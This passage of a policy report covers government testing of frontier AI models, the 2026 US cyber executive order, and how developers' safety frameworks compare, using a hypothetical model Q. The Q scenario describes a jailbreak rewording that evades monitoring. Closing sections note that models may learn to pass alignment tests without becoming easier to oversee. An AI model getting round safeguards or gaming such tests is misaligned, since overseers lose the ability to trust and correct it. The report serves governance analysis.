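| Hacking challenges at "technical non-expert" level, ten attempts | UK | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking challenges at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, ten attempts | UK | 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (100% is the best human result) | US | 48% | 49% |
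| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

In biology, US AISI found that o1 answered research questions about as well as the other models and improved when it had specialist software. UK AISI did not publish its biology results.

By the institutes' own formula, the standard error on a score of 45% over 40 puzzles is about 8 percentage points, nearly as large as o1's 10-point lead. The lead is still probably real, because o1 solved every puzzle that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography puzzles that none of them did. The apprentice-level score is also in doubt, because the technical report gives 46%, but US AISI and UK AISI's official summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives 36%. o1 matched the best comparison model if the score was 46%, but was clearly worse if it was 36%.

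The results may also understate what o1 could do. The early version that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, and the testers could only partly work around this. They also spent much less on each task than hiring a human expert would have cost.

The institutes concluded that o1 performed largely on par with the comparison models, except in cryptography, where it was more capable. This finding concerns marginal risk and would hold even if all the models were dangerous. Nor could anyone use the institutes' report to work out o1's cybersecurity grade under OpenAI's rule at the time, because the grade depended partly on how much a model sped up attackers, and the institutes had measured only which puzzles o1 could solve alone.

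### New names and changed remits

Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. In February Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons rather than bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described CAISI's role as the industry's "primary point of contact" within the government.

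Testing continued under the new names. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That month it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit instructions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The agreements allow testing in classified settings and involve experts from across the government.

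According to NIST, the agreements are meant to support information sharing, encourage voluntary product improvements, and help the government understand AI capabilities and the state of international competition. NIST does not list advising on whether a model should be released as one of their purposes.

### A classified threshold for cyber risk

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached that threshold, in consultation with other officials.

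The agencies also had to design a voluntary process with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order doesn't specify how much time must pass between the partners' access and public release.

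Thirty days is roughly equal to the 20 business days that the European code suggests for testing most risks. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry pushed for 14.

The order covers the harm, the threshold and the test, which are three of the seven parts of a release rule. It keeps the test classified and does not require anyone to publish the threshold. It does not specify what safeguards a covered model needs or how much risk is tolerable. It leaves the release decision to the developer, so the order alone would not prevent a release on schedule even if the test showed alarming capabilities. It states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or "preclearance".

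The order does not mention CAISI, although NIST's director has a role in the consultations. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* cites reports that some officials wanted the traditional security agencies to handle such work. It adds that, days after the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job.

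### Two interventions in June

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government imposed export controls without waiting for the new process, which led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of laws on transfers of sensitive technology, because it targeted the mere use of a model. The order's language on licensing did not prevent this, since it limits only what that section authorises and does not affect powers under other laws.

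The government's own testing does not seem to have prompted the controls. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government and UK AISI had both attacked Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The controls followed the separate report by Amazon researchers, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, nearly all new releases would stop. But it said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

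CAISI later tested both the original and improved safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, the Commerce Department had restricted a model whose original safeguards its own experts rated highly. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that the department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to further steps against misuse.

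By then the government had also intervened at OpenAI. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology had asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. It was the first time the American government had made such a request before a launch.

OpenAI confirmed the request the next day. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it would start with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". This wording is milder than the press accounts. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that customers first needed clearance from the government, and The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, described approval customer by customer. In the most concrete account, WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You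 Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said that the company sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it, but they could not give details of how the White House made its choices.

During the 13-day preview, CAISI tested the model and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quoted a source who said the administration had then given a green light. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

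The official was right about the executive order, but the Commerce Department had just forced the best models of an OpenAI rival off the market, so a government request would have seemed less optional to the company. A legal commentary published by Mondaq similarly argues that participation in the framework as a whole may prove nearly mandatory, because refusing could bring scrutiny and damage a company's reputation.

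The evidence behind the request is unclear. OpenAI had concluded that Sol was below its Critical threshold, because the model found flaws and building blocks for attacks in two browsers but did not produce a complete attack by itself. The government may have known more or used a lower threshold. It did not publish a finding when it requested the limits or when it dropped the request, so outsiders can't tell whether the 13 days produced better safeguards, new evidence or only reassurance. OpenAI accepted the limits as a short-term step but said that such a process should not become the default, because it keeps useful tools from defenders and other users.

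### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The statement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. A White House official did not explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026).

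OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended a meeting about it the next day. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies there agreed to the arrangement, while smaller developers were unhappy at being left out. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participants will see the details, and it was unclear whether allied governments could be among the trusted partners. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

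There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, because developers can't train a model on tasks they have never seen. A classified test can also include software flaws that only the government knows about. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points to a related difficulty: the abilities that strengthen defenders also make sophisticated attacks easier.

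None of this requires a secret threshold. OpenAI publishes a description of the hacking ability that counts as High without revealing its test questions, and the NSA could do the same. Because the threshold is currently secret, a developer outside the process can't prepare for it, and the public would not know if officials raised it just before an important American model reached it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The checks would take time and resources, but the centres already have secure facilities and contracts with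 the Defense Department. The proposal would make the classification of models more reliable, though it would not settle what safeguards a covered model needs.

### Why the institutes do not call a model safe

The report on o1 contains a disclaimer that readers should not take its results as an indication that any system is "safe or appropriate for release". The institutes tested an early version of the model in three areas, with methods that were still changing. They measured only what the model could do, which is one part of the risk.

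Critics of this restraint can argue that it lets the developer decide what counts as a pass, while the institute's testing lends the developer credibility. A company can tell customers that two governments tested its model, and few customers will read the disclaimer. Even a careful institute cannot fully control how a company uses its findings. Anthropic, for example, reported CAISI's praise for Anthropic's safeguards.

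The usual reply is that measurement has to come before certification, and the o1 test supports this. A certificate based on that test would have been worth very little, because the test used only 40 puzzles, the model struggled with its tools, and two official documents give different scores. It might also have done harm by persuading people that the question was settled.

That reply is a convincing argument against certifying models as safe, but a less convincing one against issuing warnings. A single reliable jailbreak shows that a safeguard can fail, even though testing can never prove that it will hold. An institute could therefore announce, before a test, which results would lead it to advise a delay, without ever calling a model safe. The main obstacle is that companies grant access voluntarily. If an institute publicly opposed a launch, the company might not let it test the next model.

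Neither institute has published a finding that is known to have stopped or delayed a release. The closest case is GPT-5.6, which CAISI tested while access was limited, but the restriction came from the White House and the test results are not public. Anthropic released Fable 5 despite UK AISI's partial success against the model's safeguards.

The institutes have had more effect on safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that both bodies tested several versions of the company's classifiers before it deployed models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and that their findings helped it strengthen its defences. OpenAI likewise patched the universal attacks that UK AISI found in ChatGPT agent. Both companies were willing to fix specific problems that government testers showed them, but it is unknown whether they would also have postponed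 a launch on the testers' advice, since neither institute has publicly given such advice.

### Britain's proposed agreement

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

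The compact's independent checks could give bodies such as UK AISI more authority if governments agreed that developers must allow tests and respond to the results. The compact is still a proposal, however, and the announcement set no threshold for release. Burnham also indicated, according to Business Quarter, that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. Until Parliament passes one, UK AISI will still depend on developers' consent.

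## The definitions side by side

Burnham's compact calls for independent checks on AI developers, but the checkers would need a standard to apply, and the existing rules differ. The table compares six of them. It uses Meta's framework from February 2025 and xAI's from August 2025, and either company may have revised its framework since.

| Rule | Biology threshold | Cyber threshold | AI research threshold | Acceptance criterion | Rivals' conduct | Internal deployment | Outside review |
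|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | "Significantly help" people with basic training, or "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | None | "Double the rate of progress", or replace all its researchers | Risks "justified by corresponding benefits" | Helps determine when Anthropic must delay | Risk Reports cover the riskiest internal models | Compulsory for some Risk Reports |
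| OpenAI (April 2025) | Meaningfully helps novices create a known threat | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits flaws | Equals a mid-career engineer for every researcher | "Sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Can lower safeguards, with an announcement | Safeguards for some High and all Critical models | Not compulsory |
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Adds severe expected harm | Progress well above "historical rates", or automates a team | Risk at "an acceptable level" | Can count in favour of release | Review of large-scale use at a critical level for AI research | Not compulsory |
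| Meta (February 2025) | Enables a listed attack scenario | Enables a listed attack scenario | None | No significant uplift left after safeguards | Part of the baseline | Development stops at the critical level | Not compulsory |
| xAI (August 2025) | Question sets | Question sets | None | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | Not part of the pass mark | Pass mark applies to deployment | Not compulsory |
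| European code (July 2025) | Set by each provider | Set by each provider | Part of loss of control | Risks "determined to be acceptable" | Does not justify weaker safeguards | Covered, but the Act may exclude testing | Outside testing, with exceptions; the AI Office can challenge |

Under Meta's framework, staff first write scenarios in which a model contributes to a disaster, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, and then ask how much the model would help. If the model would uniquely make a scenario possible and no safeguard could prevent it, the risk is critical and Meta stops development. If the model would give significant help without making the scenario possible, Meta does not release the model until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.

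xAI's framework has something the others lack, a published numerical pass mark for safeguards. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. It must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Outsiders can check such a rule easily, but the figure for restricted requests is generous. If every reworded request had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, an attacker who tried 20 times would succeed at least once with a probability of 64%.

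### Shared words and different duties

The companies' rules follow a common template. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes it as naming in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. The rules also share a vocabulary of "significant" help, "severe" harm and "acceptable" risk. Anthropic admits in its policy that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It thinks third parties should eventually decide whether a developer's safety argument is adequate.

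The rules are most alike in substance on known biological weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all worry about attackers with modest skills or resources, and all three expect safeguards before general release. The rules differ more on nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from its policy in February 2026. OpenAI studies these risks without setting thresholds, while Google and the European code still include them. A model useful only for designing a nuclear weapon could therefore cross a threshold at Google but not at Anthropic or OpenAI.

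On AI research, Anthropic's one threshold falls somewhere between OpenAI's two. If AI makes a company's progress three times as fast as it would otherwise be, and three times as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, the company meets Anthropic's threshold. It still falls short of the speed test in OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The company would probably have reached OpenAI's High threshold much earlier, since that requires only a very good assistant for every researcher. Google would presumably call a tripling "substantially faster", but a company at one and a half times the old pace could argue either way.

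Differing baselines add to the confusion. According to Mowshowitz, METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. Anthropic's threshold uses progress without significant help from AI. If AI was already speeding up research in 2025, the increase over a baseline without AI would be larger than METR's figure.

OpenAI and Google can justify weaker protection by pointing to a careless rival. Anthropic's policy addresses the reverse case, promising a significant effort to match a competitor's significantly better safeguard if Anthropic could do so at similar cost, though it need not delay a release in the meantime. If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high and cites rivals' models to justify going ahead, it has to explain how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation.

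For internal models, Anthropic's rule mainly requires disclosure. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. OpenAI's rule requires safeguards for some internal uses, and the European code requires the provider to find the risk acceptable. A company could satisfy Anthropic's disclosure rule by reporting an alarming risk that would be unacceptable under the European code.

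Anthropic has the most detailed rules on choosing outside reviewers. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. When a full review is compulsory, Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The European code requires outside testing more often, but testing a model's abilities is a narrower task than judging whether the company's whole argument is sound.

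### One model under five rules

A hypothetical model, Q, gives no real help with biology and has not sped up AI research. Working alone, it can break into reasonably well-defended company networks, well enough to reach Google's critical level for cybersecurity. Q answers 40 of a fixed set of 1,000 restricted requests. Hired attackers then find a way of rewording requests that gets Q to help with most kinds of attack, and the developer's monitoring doesn't detect it. A rival already sells an equally capable model with no safeguards. The developer wants to put Q on general release.

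| Rule | Verdict on Q | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Release allowed | It has no cyber threshold |
| OpenAI | No release under the normal rule | Q is High for cybersecurity, and the rewording defeats its safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Release possible | Google can take the rival's unprotected model into account |
| xAI | Release allowed, if the test set does not include the rewording | Q answers 4% of restricted requests, below the limit of 5% |
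| European code | Probably no release | The safety margin has to allow for attackers who get around safeguards |

OpenAI could still release Q by invoking its clause on rivals, but it would have to announce this, which Google would not have to do. Under the European code, the developer could set its own very tolerant limit and try to defend it, but the AI Office could ask why the developer considered the known attack acceptable.

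Anthropic's separate compliance framework does cover cyberattacks, and Anthropic can hold back a model even when its policy does not require it to. So the table shows what each rule requires, which may differ from what the company would do. If the rival withdrew its model, OpenAI would lose its exception and Google would lose an argument for release, while Anthropic's and xAI's verdicts would stay the same. If the developer blocked the rewording instead, Q could probably pass all five.

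### Independent ratings

Researchers who compare the rules get different results partly because they ask different questions. METR's *Common Elements* counts provisions without grading them, which makes the policies look fairly similar.

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, is much harsher. Its paper *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risk, and how it governs the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

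METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies, while Stelling and colleagues found that companies generally fail to specify capability thresholds for pausing. Both findings can be right, because a company that promises to stop if safeguards are inadequate has set a halting condition, even if it never names the capability that would make it stop.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than companies' written safety frameworks. In the July 2025 edition, outside experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators, including ones on current harms, governance and information sharing. SaferAI published company ratings the same month.

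| Company | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C- | 20% |
| Meta | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | 18% |

The raters agree on the top two and disagree about Google and Meta. The two-point gap on SaferAI's scale is too small to mean much. The Institute's wider gap probably reflects its broader criteria, which give credit for research and disclosure that add little to a company's written method of managing risk. The Midas Project gave Anthropic a B- for how well it kept its Seoul promises, but those promises are loosely worded, so this is an easier test than SaferAI's.

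These grades also predate the current versions of Anthropic's and Google's rules. In July 2026, the Institute's reviewers found weaker pause commitments at four of the five companies in the table. Ziosi and colleagues' 2026 study points to missing safety margins, a fault that someone counting provisions could easily overlook. None of these comparisons tests the same model against every rule, so readers cannot tell from a high grade whether the company would have held back Q.

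### Proposals for shared measures

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began arguing for common measures. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported that he hoped for voluntary slowdowns until shared safety standards existed. Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents.

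Anthropic had by then proposed three measures of its own: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) reported them on 17 September. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included internal figures and a plan to let outside evaluators monitor them. The measures could show the public that AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, but a company would still need a rule for deciding when there was too much automation or too little oversight.

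OpenAI's main proposal came on 22 November, when Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for a shared measure based on how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The average loss over a body of text is the model's log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would score about 0.92, and at 50% it would score about 0.69.

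*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the central paragraph of Pachocki's proposal. In it, Pachocki predicts that new transformative abilities will appear at about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree not to pass a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One example of such a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

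This measure is attractive because nobody has to guess which dangerous ability will appear next. It could also give earlier warning than a test of a finished product. But models might reach such limits in quick succession. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would take eleven months at the old pace but less than seven weeks at the new one, which is very little time to develop a better way of monitoring models.

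The data behind that trend are limited to 13 models, tested on text from OpenAI's own codebase. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledged having little test data. The post doubts Ord's explanation and considers the measure useful but incomplete.

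Comparing companies is harder because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second model appears to be in Pachocki's danger zone. Davidmanheim raised this problem because Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for it was not hard and that they had not yet made a specific proposal. Measuring loss per character would remove the difference in this example, but the companies would still have to agree on the test text.

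Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on Davidmanheim's post, thought a company could cheat by making a model's perplexity worse while barely affecting its useful abilities. Davidmanheim disagreed about how easy cheating would be and thought most other measures would be easier to game, but he agreed that a limit on pretraining alone would be insufficient.

Anthropic raised the same objection in its response and supported it with data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but pointed out that it does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. The Japanese news site oaoage lists some of the post's figures, including scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses.

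| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan warns that limiting loss alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. He would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and other developers, but the companies have not agreed on how to weigh the measures or what combination would require a pause.

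On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* extended the proposal to include limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which could rise as safety and human abilities improved. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on whether people can monitor a model. It has not set the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A working agreement would also have to name who reviews that evidence and who can require a pause.

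The monitoring check may be harder to write than the capability limit. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report alignment test results, but outsiders struggle to tell whether training has improved a model's behaviour or only taught it to pass the tests. If the shared milestone were one of those tests, a developer could meet it and resume scaling with a model that was no easier to monitor.
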